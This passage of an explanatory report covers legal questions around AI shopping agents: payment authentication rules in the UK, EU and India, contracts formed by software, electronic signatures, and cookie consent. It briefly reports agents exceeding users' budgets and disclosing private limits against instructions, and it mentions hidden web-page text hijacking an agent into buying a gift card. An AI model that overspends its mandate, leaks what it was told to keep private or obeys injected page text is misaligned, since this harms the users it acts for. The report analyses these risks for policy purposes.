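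The card networks could settle many of these disputes without waiting for a court, as they did when they adopted zero liability to persuade people to use cards. Their existing dispute categories adequately cover purchases from fake shops, but are much less suited to an agent that exceeds its limit, because the cardholder gave it the card and the shop did what the agent asked. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association was still urging the industry to consider rules for agents. Taylor Wessing expects payment service providers to need revised agreements with the networks to cover unauthorised purchases by agents.

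Agents may also stop using cards. Merchants' card fees help pay for chargebacks and zero-liability protection. Some crypto and AI companies are building cheaper payment systems that bypass the card networks, with no guarantee of similar protection. An agent told to find the lowest total price could choose one of these systems to save the customer a euro, and the customer might not learn that chargebacks were unavailable until a counterfeit product arrived.

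## How payment regulators are changing their rules

The UK and India have begun to relax the requirement for a new check on the payer at each payment, but neither has finished. The UK government wants to take the details of strong customer authentication out of fixed technical standards and let its financial regulator rewrite them. Payment companies in India are testing arrangements in which the customer passes a check once, when setting the terms, and an agent spends the money later. The EU is keeping its rule that ties each authentication to one amount and one payee, so any relief for agents there will have to come from the exemptions that the European Banking Authority drafts.

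### What UK payment firms have to do now

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other payment firms in the UK, published a good deal about agents in 2026 but did not change the basic check on online payments. An issuer still has to ask the payer for two authentication elements unless an exemption applies. At the start of the year, UK regulators were saying that their rulebooks were broad enough to cover AI for now, according to the law firm Linklaters.

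The most detailed guidance so far is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page that went online on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists what firms should work out before customers' agents start contacting them:

- how to tell an agent from the customer
- which consents the customer has given
- how far the agent's authority goes
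- where customers can turn for help when an agent makes a mistake

The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. It did not give an answer, so one bank could refuse all such payments while another accepted them up to £100. A customer with accounts at both could then use the same agent with only one of their cards.

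Recognising the agent may be the hardest item on the list. A bank can identify an agent that pays with a token a card network issued to it, but can't distinguish an agent that logs in with the customer's password from the customer. Firms can therefore meet this expectation most easily for agents that identify themselves, which are probably the less risky ones. Freshfields adds that payment firms must decide whether they can ensure that a payment matches the payer's instructions, which is difficult for a bank that never received them.

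Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplied the AI. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time. They must also comply with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need.

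An AI company whose agent provides a payment service may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA has said it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation. Parliament decides which services require authorisation, so the FCA cannot simply waive the requirement for a promising product.

The FCA has since outlined good and poor practice for firms and wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of such practice from its supervision and tests with companies. These examples help a firm guess what a supervisor will object to, but they don't specify how a customer should authenticate a purchase that an agent makes overnight.

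### Four regulators and one agent

A shopping agent also handles personal data and makes choices that consumer law covers, so the FCA has acted jointly with the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), describes how existing law applies to personal agents and how the four regulators will work together.

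The DRCF regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about what they expect from companies launching agents (DRCF, 2026). Some firms had approached them early, but others had not, or had not been equally open with every regulator. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, reads the letter as a warning to the big technology companies to talk to regulators before launching agents. The letter does not change the law on authentication.

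Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF* that the forum has no power to break a deadlock between its members. Agent payments could easily cause one, because a full record of what the customer told the agent would help a bank prove consent but is also personal data that the ICO might want firms to delete sooner.

### What the FCA has only planned

In its *Regulatory Priorities* for payment firms, published in March 2026, the FCA promised to consider, with the Treasury, "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) called this the regulator's most concrete policy commitment on the technology to date, and the law firm Browne Jacobson noted that the FCA had not raised the subject before in its supervisory communications to the sector.

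FCA officials seemed to differ in how keen they were on change. In April Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that agentic commerce demanded "a fundamentally new approach" (Rusu, 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*). In June the FCA's chief executive stressed continuity in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, saying that accountability had to remain clear, with the right human oversight.

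In July, the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the review found the regulatory framework still fit for purpose, though some of its recommendations call for adapting the rules. Mills doubted that full autonomy would be compatible with that framework or with what British society wants. One chief executive joked to the review that financial services might need a Turing test.

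The review recommended that the FCA "enable the foundations for agentic finance", and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes six building blocks for this. One is data about the agent's goal, what it could observe and what happened. For the shoe customer, this data would be the request for size 42 under €120, the offers the agent found and the pair that arrived. Another is identity, so that a firm knows who authorised an agent and what it is allowed to do. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity, and competing standards could fill the gap.

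The FCA will also review which activities need authorisation within three to six months of the report (between October 2026 and January 2027), according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility will stay as they are.

In October the FCA announced a plan that comes closer to addressing the problem of a customer who is asleep when their agent tries to pay. Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) set out plans for a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026)). In a purchase, these correspond roughly to which agent is paying, what the customer let it do, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how it carries out the payment.

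The FCA also intends to hold an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers. A sprint can produce proposals, but the FCA normally has to consult before it makes rules. Until the rules change, a UK bank that wants to let customers delegate purchases has to do so within the existing check and its exemptions.

### Replacing technical rules with outcomes

The change that could matter most to AI agents began before many people used them to shop. In its 2024 National Payments Vision, the UK government said it would start removing strong customer authentication requirements from the technical standards so that the FCA could put parts of them into its own rules and guidance. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator described the purpose as "more agile and outcome-based regulation".

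Under a fixed technical rule, issuers must use a specified method, such as tying a code to one amount and one payee. An outcome-based rule could instead require issuers to ensure that an agent cannot spend more than the customer approved. Issuers would choose the method and have to show that it worked. This example is only illustrative, since the FCA has not settled on an outcome for agents.

Contactless cards offer a small precedent. After a consultation, the FCA let firms with suitable fraud controls set their own contactless limits from March 2026, in place of a fixed £100. Contactless payments are a simpler case than payments by AI agents, though, because a person holds the card to the reader and can see what they are buying.

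Rewriting the technical standards would not be enough to let an agent buy shoes while the customer sleeps. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 also require issuers to link an online payment to a specific amount and payee. The Treasury would have to change those regulations or let the FCA replace the requirement.

A UK Treasury consultation that ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026 proposed moving detailed technical requirements from the regulations into Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. It also asked about authentication and liability for payments by AI agents. If the requirement to link authentication to a specific amount and payee is among those that move, the FCA could relax it without new legislation.

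Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent for agents' transactions and sees two ways to adapt the authentication check. The FCA could accept tokens limited in time and scope, or write new authentication standards for delegated authority. New standards would give banks more certainty, because they would not have to argue that a token issued in advance satisfies a rule about a later payment.

The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) warned against adding regulation too early and asked regulators to target specific points of genuine uncertainty. This is a good argument against a general code for agents but a weak one against new authentication rules, because lawyers already disagree about whether an earlier authentication check is enough.

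UK officials increasingly accept that customers cannot approve every action an agent takes. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, the speaker said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". The speaker also named consent to multiple transactions as one of the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards.

### India reserves the money first

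The Reserve Bank of India has long required an additional check on most online payments. Its authentication directions, in effect since April 2026, require at least two factors for a digital payment unless an exemption applies. When no physical card is present, at least one factor must produce proof unique to the transaction. An agent with only a stored password therefore fails the Indian check for much the same reason it fails the European one.

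The Reserve Bank relaxes the rule for recurring payments under an e-mandate, a customer's standing permission for a merchant to collect money. The customer passes the extra check when registering the e-mandate, and later payments up to a limit need no further check. In December 2023 the Reserve Bank raised the limit to ₹100,000 for mutual funds, insurance premiums and credit card bills, and left it at ₹15,000 for most other payments.

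The customer must also receive a notice at least 24 hours before each collection and can opt out. This is useful protection for subscriptions but poorly suited to bargain hunting, because a price cut that lasts only a few hours will end before the notice period does.

Most of India's experiments with agents use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates it under the Reserve Bank's oversight. UPI handled 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026 (Seth, 2026, *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*). In an ordinary UPI payment, the customer's registered phone is one authentication factor and a PIN is the other.

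Two existing UPI functions let someone pay without entering the PIN each time. With UPI Circle, an account holder delegates payments to a secondary user. With Reserve Pay, a customer blocks part of their balance, and a merchant can then take several payments from it. In October 2025, the NPCI, the payments company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot that used these functions to let people shop inside ChatGPT.

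Banks currently limit a Reserve Pay block to about $105 for up to 90 days, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026). If a customer reserves $100 for a grocer and the agent spends $30 a week, the fourth order fails because only $10 is left, and the customer has to approve a new block. The agent can't spend the customer's other money, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

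The same limit prevents Reserve Pay from covering the €109 running shoes. Reserve Pay is also better suited to buying from a known merchant than to searching across several. When the Reserve Bank announced the underlying function in 2022, it described customers blocking money for a particular merchant. Someone who wanted an agent to choose between five shops might have to block money for each one, leaving up to $525 idle to buy one pair of shoes.

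Private companies have gone further with UPI mandates. In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched a protocol under which the consumer authorises once and the agent then selects and pays without further authentication (ANI, *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions*, 2026). Its first user was Gullak, a digital gold platform whose customers can tell an agent to buy at a target price. Gold is easier to delegate than shoes because the seller is known in advance and the agent doesn't have to choose a size.

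At the start of September, India looked close to introducing a national scheme for payments by AI agents. *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, said that the NPCI would probably unveil a Unified Agent Protocol in Mumbai the following week. The protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one, starting with purchases such as groceries. Sources told Reuters that banks' limits on blocked funds might change for agents. Users might set spending rules, with identity checks and audit trails as safeguards, but the NPCI had not confirmed the scheme (Kanchwala, in *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval*).

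The protocol was "temporarily on hold" on 11 September, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). NPCI was working on user protection, governance standards and the liabilities that could arise if agents act outside their authority. India already had the technology to reserve money and delegate payments, so the delay appears to have been mainly about who pays when a delegated payment goes wrong.

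### Where to put the check

Regulators can require a check at each payment, require it when the customer delegates to an agent, or set an outcome and let firms choose. The EU's rules are closest to the per-payment approach, India's trials move the check to delegation, and the UK is considering outcomes. For a customer who has approved shops A and B for the evening's shoe search, the difference would look roughly like this:

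| What the agent tries overnight | Check at each payment | Check at delegation | Outcome set by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| €99 shoes at shop B | Waits for the customer | Goes through | Goes through if the issuer accepts the earlier approval |
| €89 shoes at shop C | Waits for the customer | Fails if the permission names shops | Depends on how risky the issuer considers a new shop |
| €100 gift card at shop B, after a hijacking | Waits, but the customer may mistake it for the shoes | Goes through if the bank checks only the shop and amount | Depends on the issuer's controls |

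If the issuer must check with the customer at each payment, no money moves until the customer has had a chance to see the amount and the payee. Supervisors can also verify compliance fairly easily by looking at whether the issuer asked. But a strict rule gives customers and shops a reason to evade it. Customers tired of missing offers may give an agent their password and access to their text messages, and shops may label the agent's purchases as merchant-initiated.

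Moving the check to the moment of delegation removes much of that temptation and lets the customer decide while awake. But one bad decision then authorizes every later payment. A low cap limits the losses, though $105 doesn't buy much. Raising the cap enough to cover a laptop or a holiday would leave far more money dependent on a single check, possibly for months.

Delegation can also shift losses to customers. Once customers have agreed to payments within certain limits, a bank has a stronger argument that they authorised any poor purchase within them. A regulator that moves the check should therefore also decide who pays for an agent's mistakes at the same time, as the NPCI seems to be doing.

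An outcome-based rule could treat a €15 grocery order and a €2,000 laptop differently and accept new methods once they are shown to work. But it would need a good measure of success. The FCA could use the fraud rate, which issuers already calculate to skip checks on low-risk payments, but it would also need figures on complaints and on purchases outside customers' instructions. The fraud rate counts unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so an agent that regularly bought the wrong size with valid permission would barely affect it.

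Refunds would also become harder to judge. At present, a careless customer can still recover an unauthorised payment if the issuer failed to require strong customer authentication. If every issuer could design its own check, the customer and the issuer might first have to settle whether that check counted as strong authentication. Small issuers might refuse agents to avoid such disputes, while large ones might accept them on terms that shops could not predict.

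The UK could reduce these problems by combining the approaches. The FCA could set a required outcome and accept, as one way to meet it, a check when the customer delegates to the agent, combined with limits enforced by the bank. It could still require fresh approval for large purchases and unfamiliar payees. Banks would then have at least one method they could rely on, and customers would know when to expect a message. India's cap of about $105 is a cautious starting point, but it predates the national agent scheme and was not based on evidence about how often agents go wrong.

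## Electronic signatures and contracts made by software

Passing a payment check does not determine whether the customer has a contract with the shop. An issuer may have to refund a payment the customer never authorised, but the customer may still owe the shop the price if a contract exists.

US statutes have let software make binding contracts without human review for about 25 years. The EU leaves contract formation mostly to its member states, but its electronic signature rules allow only a natural person to sign. This matters more for larger or more formal deals, because most small purchases need no signature. In the US, the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires a signed record for a sale of goods at $500 or more, so an agent that buys a $900 laptop needs a signature that a court will count as its user's.

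### Contracts without human review in the US

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) became law on 30 June 2000, and most of it took effect that October, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7006*. Under 15 USC 7001(h), courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" was used in forming it. The term means an automated system that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time, so it covers both a shop's checkout software and a customer's AI agent.

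The clause applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The company TinyFish notes that ESIGN doesn't define what makes an action attributable. ESIGN removes the objection that no human took part, but other law has to determine whether the software's action is attributable to the customer.

Contracts made by software are governed mostly by state law. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats this rule almost word for word. The rule covers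 a shoe order placed overnight by a customer's agent through a shop's automated checkout. The drafters wanted to rule out the argument that a contract fails because nobody intended it at the moment it was made. In their view, the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters count a person's acts as including those of their software, which they regard as a tool. In one of their examples, a computer issues a purchase order in its owner's name when inventory data falls within set parameters, and both the order and the signature count as the owner's. An AI agent's purchase of a laptop within its user's budget seems much the same.

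The example does not cover an order outside the parameters. If the budget was $1,000 and the agent agrees to pay $1,400, the shop can argue that people are responsible for what their tools do, while the customer can argue that an order they had ruled out was not their act. The shop has the better argument if it could not have known about the limit. A signed permission may not change this, because under AP2 the shop normally doesn't see the maximum price.

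### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10(2) lets individuals undo a mistake they make while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose a customer buying shoes online types size 43 instead of 42, and the site takes the order without showing it again. The customer can cancel by promptly telling the shop about the error and returning the shoes, as long as the customer has not used or benefited from them. The right does not apply if the site gave the customer a chance to catch the mistake, for example on a confirmation screen. The shop cannot exclude the right in its terms.

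The rule covers only errors that individuals make, and the drafters treat a program's mistake as a system error. It therefore does not help a customer whose own agent orders size 43 when asked for size 42.

| How size 43 came to be ordered | Right to cancel under section 10(2) |
|---|---|
| Customer mistypes on the shop's site, which shows no confirmation | Yes |
| Customer mistypes, then approves a confirmation screen | No |
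| Customer asks their own agent for 42 and it orders 43 | No |
| Customer mistakenly asks their own agent for 43 | Probably not |
| Customer mistakenly asks the shop's own assistant for 43, and it orders without confirming | Probably |

In the fourth case, an individual did make the error, but not in dealing with the shop's software. If another company runs the agent, the customer could argue that the agent is that company's electronic agent. That argument fits badly with the rest of section 10(2), which is written for cases where the person whose software the customer dealt with also received the order and can take the goods back. The difficulty doesn't arise when a customer uses an assistant like Amazon's to buy from Amazon's own store, because the seller runs the assistant.

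Section 10(1) may be more useful to people who use agents. If both parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught, even if a machine made the error. A customer and a shop that both use AP2 have arguably agreed to such a procedure, because the shop is supposed to compare the basket with the items the customer approved. If the shop skips the comparison and an order for size 43 gets through, the customer has a good argument for cancelling. The argument fails if the agent listed the wrong item number before the customer signed, because the comparison would not have caught that.

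Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. US courts generally release a party from its own mistake only if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A shop has no reason to doubt an order for one pair of shoes in size 43, but if an agent confuses size with quantity and orders 42 pairs, the shop should probably ask whether the order is a mistake.

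### Signatures and seals in the EU

The EU's main law on electronic signatures is eIDAS, a 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, amended in 2024. It defines a signatory as a natural person who creates an electronic signature, which excludes both an AI agent and the company that runs it. But eIDAS does not govern how people make contracts, so it does not stop an agent from buying shoes where national law requires no signature.

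An electronic signature can be as simple as a name typed under an email. A court cannot reject it as evidence solely because it is electronic, but the court still has to decide how much the signature proves. If an agent types the name on its user's instructions, the other party can plausibly argue that the agent was only a tool the user signed with.

An advanced signature must meet stricter requirements. It must be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify them and reveal any later change to the document. The signatory must also create it with data, usually a secret key, that they can, with a high level of confidence, use under their "sole control".

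A qualified signature is an advanced signature that is created by a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signatory's identity. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. German law, for example, requires written form to limit an employment contract to a fixed term, and accepts a qualified signature in place of a handwritten one. An agent that handles a job-seeker's paperwork can fill in such a contract, but the job-seeker has to sign it.

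Organisations can also use electronic seals, which show that a document came from a particular legal person, such as a company, and has not been altered since. For an advanced seal, eIDAS requires the organisation to have control of the sealing data, but not sole control. A company can therefore set its software to seal invoices and order confirmations with no employee present or reviewing them.

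Consumers cannot have seals. The company behind an agent could seal a record of what the agent did. The seal would be good evidence of where the record came from, but it would not be the customer's signature. An AI company's signature on an AP2 permission is similar evidence.

### Sole control of a remote signature

Many people keep their signing key on a provider's server and unlock it for each document, typically by confirming on a phone. eIDAS permits this as long as the signatory has sole control over the key's use. Sole control therefore depends on who can make the server use the key, not on who physically holds it.

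An agent can send a job-seeker's employment contract to a signing service. If the service then shows the contract to the job-seeker, who approves it, the job-seeker keeps sole control of the signing key. If the agent has the job-seeker's password and reads the confirmation code from their text messages, it can use the key too, and the job-seeker no longer has sole control. The signature will still look valid to the employer, because verification checks only the key, the certificate and whether the document has changed.

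The job-seeker might instead approve the exact contract in the evening and let the agent trigger the signature overnight, once the employer has confirmed the start date. EN 419 241-1, the European standard for signing servers, has a stricter level that requires data linking the signatory's authentication to the particular document each time the signing key is used. This requirement resembles dynamic linking for payments. Approving a finished contract in advance seems compatible with it, but a general instruction to sign any contract that pays over €4,000 a month is not, because there is no document to link to.

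eIDAS requires a high level of confidence that a person is in control of the software. This is difficult to claim for an agent that a malicious web page might redirect, even if the person arguably keeps control by setting precise rules.

### The European Digital Identity Wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet will make qualified signatures much easier to get. The 2024 amendment requires every member state to provide at least one wallet by late December 2026. Individuals will be able to sign with it for free, although a country may limit free signing to non-professional use. An agent could prepare a document and pass it to the wallet, where the user would decide whether to sign.

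The wallet can also hold official proof that one person may represent another. For example, a woman could use it to show that she may act for her elderly father. She could not give her AI agent the same status, because under the regulation a user must be a natural or legal person, or a natural person representing one.

She could still use her wallet to sign the permission an agent carries, as AP2 envisages. That signature would be her own and strong evidence of what she allowed, but it would not count as her signature on a contract the agent found later. If the law required that contract to be in writing, she would have to sign again.

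### The UN's model law

The United Nations has written general rules on contracts made by software, which countries can choose to enact. Its commission on international trade law adopted these rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended them to governments that December (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Article 5 prevents courts from treating a contract as invalid solely because no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 has the attribution rule that ESIGN lacks. The parties can agree on how to attribute the software's actions, and if they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the shoe purchase, this is probably the customer, even if an AI company runs the agent on its servers.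 The customer may still have a claim against the company, but the model law leaves that claim to other rules.

The model law explicitly covers software that may give different outputs for the same input. A user cannot escape responsibility for an action by the software solely because the outcome was unexpected. But under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

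Article 8 would probably release a customer whose agent ordered 42 pairs of shoes, but not one whose agent ordered a single pair in the wrong size. It would also protect businesses. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reproduces a satirical post in which a chatbot agrees to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. A real buyer could not hold a dealer to that price under Article 8, because anyone would know that the dealer did not expect it.

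Article 8 gives a customer less help when hidden text on a web page hijacks their agent and makes it buy a €100 gift card. UNCITRAL's guide lists outside interference as a cause of unexpected actions, but the customer escapes the contract only if the shop should have known. A shop that routinely sells gift cards would have no reason to suspect this purchase. The customer's payment card issuer might therefore have to refund the payment while the contract with the shop still stood.

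No country enacted the model law in 2025. The six enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) lists for that year were all of its other model laws. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the model law into EU law or to issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms instead. At its July 2026 session, UNCITRAL asked its secretariat to help develop model terms with the European Law Institute and other experts, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (ICLRC, 2026), a report by a Russian research centre that attended as an observer. Such terms could arrive sooner than legislation, and the parties to a contract can override both Articles 7 and 8 by agreement. Businesses can negotiate their terms, but a consumer would probably have to accept whatever the shop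 or the AI company wrote.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Article 8 depends partly on what the other party knew, but that party may also have left everything to a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using software. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside prices. The platform then automatically bought ether from B2C2 to close the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2's software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, for times when the market was almost empty. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

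Quoine argued that the contracts were void because they rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The programs always gave the same output for the same input and had no knowledge of their own, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known between writing the software and the trades. It found that he had not set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken party would accept it. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have considered how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and he concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

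With an AI agent, it is harder to tell whose knowledge counts. The shoe customer did not program the agent, and the engineers who trained it knew nothing about the order. Suppose a shop mistakenly lists the €115 shoes at €1.15 and the agent buys them overnight, while everybody is asleep. On the majority's approach, the shop might have to show that somebody on the customer's side knew about the mistake before the purchase. Mance's approach suits AI agents better, because it would be enough that any sensible buyer would have noticed the mistake, even if no human was paying attention.

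### Whether the older rules fit AI agents

Doubts about these rules predate AI agents. In *Contracts and Electronic Agents*, Kis (2004) argued that existing principles did not provide an appropriate framework for contracts made by software. AI agents strengthen the objection because they sometimes disregard their instructions. Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which agents shopping for a phone substantially exceeded the user's budget 10% of the time, and closer to 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. The agents also routinely revealed private budget limits after being told not to. If the law treats such an agent as a tool, the user bears the risk of behaviour they neither designed nor wanted.

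A paper by Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), and law professor David Hoffman calls for new legal infrastructure for agents' transactions. The association's announcement of the paper, *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, raises the problem of an agent that has agreed to something when nobody can explain what it agreed to or on whose authority.

Defenders of the older rules can point out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's drafters foresaw much of this. In 1999 they assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but the National Conference added in its comments that AI might one day let such agents "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also treats the Act as governing agents' mistaken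 purchases. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* goes further, with the starting hypothesis that existing law can "easily be leveraged" to solve many of the problems.

The defenders are right that a contract exists. Nothing in section 14 depends on the software being predictable, and if courts refused to recognise agents' contracts, customers could not hold shops to the good prices their agents had found. The critics have a better case on mistakes. Section 10(2) protects only an individual who made the error, and the *Quoine* majority asked what the programmer knew. A rule like Article 8 would fill part of that gap without replacing the rest of the law.

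US reform does not seem close. The National Conference, now called the Uniform Law Commission, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). The committees will cover subjects from pet ownership after divorce to car subscriptions, but none will revisit electronic agents.

### Documents that still need a person

ESIGN and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act both exclude wills. US states traditionally require witnesses to a will, who may notice if the person signing is confused or under pressure. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019 allows electronic wills in states that have adopted it, but still requires human witnesses or, in some versions, a notary. An agent could help draft a will but could not make one for its user.

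Section 11 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a notary sign electronically but keeps the notary's other duties. In the drafters' example, the notary must be in the room with the buyer and confirm the buyer's identity. Many US states now let the buyer appear by video instead. In Germany, a notary must read a contract for the sale of land aloud to the parties. A buyer may send a representative with a power of attorney, but the representative must also be a person.

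Even a qualified electronic signature is not enough for some acts. German law does not accept electronic form for dismissing an employee or for a private individual's guarantee of another person's debt.

The checks on US property deeds may become stricter. A new Uniform Law Commission committee is working on deed fraud, in which somebody records a sale or mortgage of a home without the owner's authority. It will consider measures including dual authentication for notarial acts and a freeze that owners can put on their title.

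## Consent and consumer information when an agent clicks

A court can enforce an order that an agent placed even if nobody read the terms, because it mainly needs to know whose order it was. Consent rules are stricter because they depend on what the person knew and wanted. An agent that buys running shoes overnight can therefore bind its user to the purchase but fail to give valid consent to an advertising cookie on the same website.

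### The four elements of consent to cookies

The duty to get consent for cookies comes from the EU's ePrivacy Directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines that consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. UK law uses the same definition.

Suppose the agent finds the shoes at shop C, which the customer has never heard of. A notice hides the price, so the agent clicks "Accept all" at three in the morning.

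Consent has to indicate the customer's wishes, and a click the customer never foresaw reflects only how the agent gets past notices. The click still looks unambiguous, and shop C probably can't distinguish it from the customer's own. Recital 32 of the GDPR accepts "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent, so a customer could consent in advance through a privacy setting in the agent's app.

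Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without suffering for it. An agent may accept a consent notice to finish its task, even if its user would have refused. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes the risk that an agent will give consent or enter into contracts for its user in exchange for access to a service such as news.

To be specific, consent must relate to particular purposes, such as measuring the site's audience or building advertising profiles. Telling an agent to "accept whatever you need to" doesn't specify any such purpose. To be informed, the customer must know at least who wants the data and why. No rule in the GDPR treats what an agent has read in the notice as its user's knowledge. Where lawmakers wanted to let somebody else consent, they provided for it, as they did for parents consenting on behalf of young children.

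The unforeseen click is therefore probably not consent. Article 7 of the GDPR requires the organisation that relies on consent to prove it. If shop C can't, its tracking is unlawful, even though its notice was correct and it had no practical way to spot the agent. Contract law, by contrast, tends to put the risk on the customer whose software made the mistake.

### Standing instructions

A customer who tells the agent to refuse all tracking avoids most of these problems. The GDPR sets no conditions for a valid refusal, so the instruction works even on sites the customer has never heard of and for purposes nobody has explained. An instruction to accept all tracking does not work the same way, because acceptance has to meet all four conditions for valid consent on every site. An instruction to let shops A and B measure their audience and to refuse everything else has a reasonable chance of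 being valid, provided the customer knew what the two shops would do with the data.

The agent can also ignore the notice if it doesn't block the page. The effect of ignoring it depends on where the customer lives. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a study of web tracking in several countries, an untouched notice counts as a refusal in Germany and Spain, but in California it leaves the visitor opted in.

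Agents may not choose the private option by default. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models, all now old, on three kinds of cookie notice, ten times each. Every notice had an "Accept All" button and put detailed settings behind a further click.

| Notice | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
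| Box that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box with sensational, conflicting claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the three models accepted the footer every time, although it didn't stop them from doing anything. No model opened the detailed settings, where a person could have made a specific choice. Crude pressure made all three less likely to accept, so an ordinary, polite notice got far more acceptances than a manipulative one.

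### What data protection authorities want from agents

The UK regulator, the ICO, has shown most interest in agents that protect their users. *Innovation opportunities*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, encourages developers to explore software that reads privacy policies and cookie statements and compares them with the user's preferences. In a survey the ICO commissioned, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings. The ICO also lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. A privacy agent would add to that risk because it has to know what its user wants to keep private.

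The AEPD deals more directly with agents that accept things on a user's behalf. Its guidance is mainly for organisations, such as an employer whose agent books business travel. Under the guidance, an outside service may legitimately ask the agent's user for consent, as long as the user isn't mistaken about whom they are dealing with and the agent cannot consent automatically "without some kind of control". That wording seems to allow a standing instruction as well as a confirmation for each site.

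Among other safeguards, the AEPD suggests lists of permitted and forbidden uses of data, and human approval before actions that could create legal liability. It also suggests that agents use one-time tokens with outside services in place of the user's identity. An agent that accepts something under a token has much less power to commit the user. Tokens work for looking things up, but a shop needs a name and address to deliver shoes.

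An organisation can't escape responsibility by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the AEPD regards agents as a technical means of processing data, so whoever deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible.

### A signal in place of the notice

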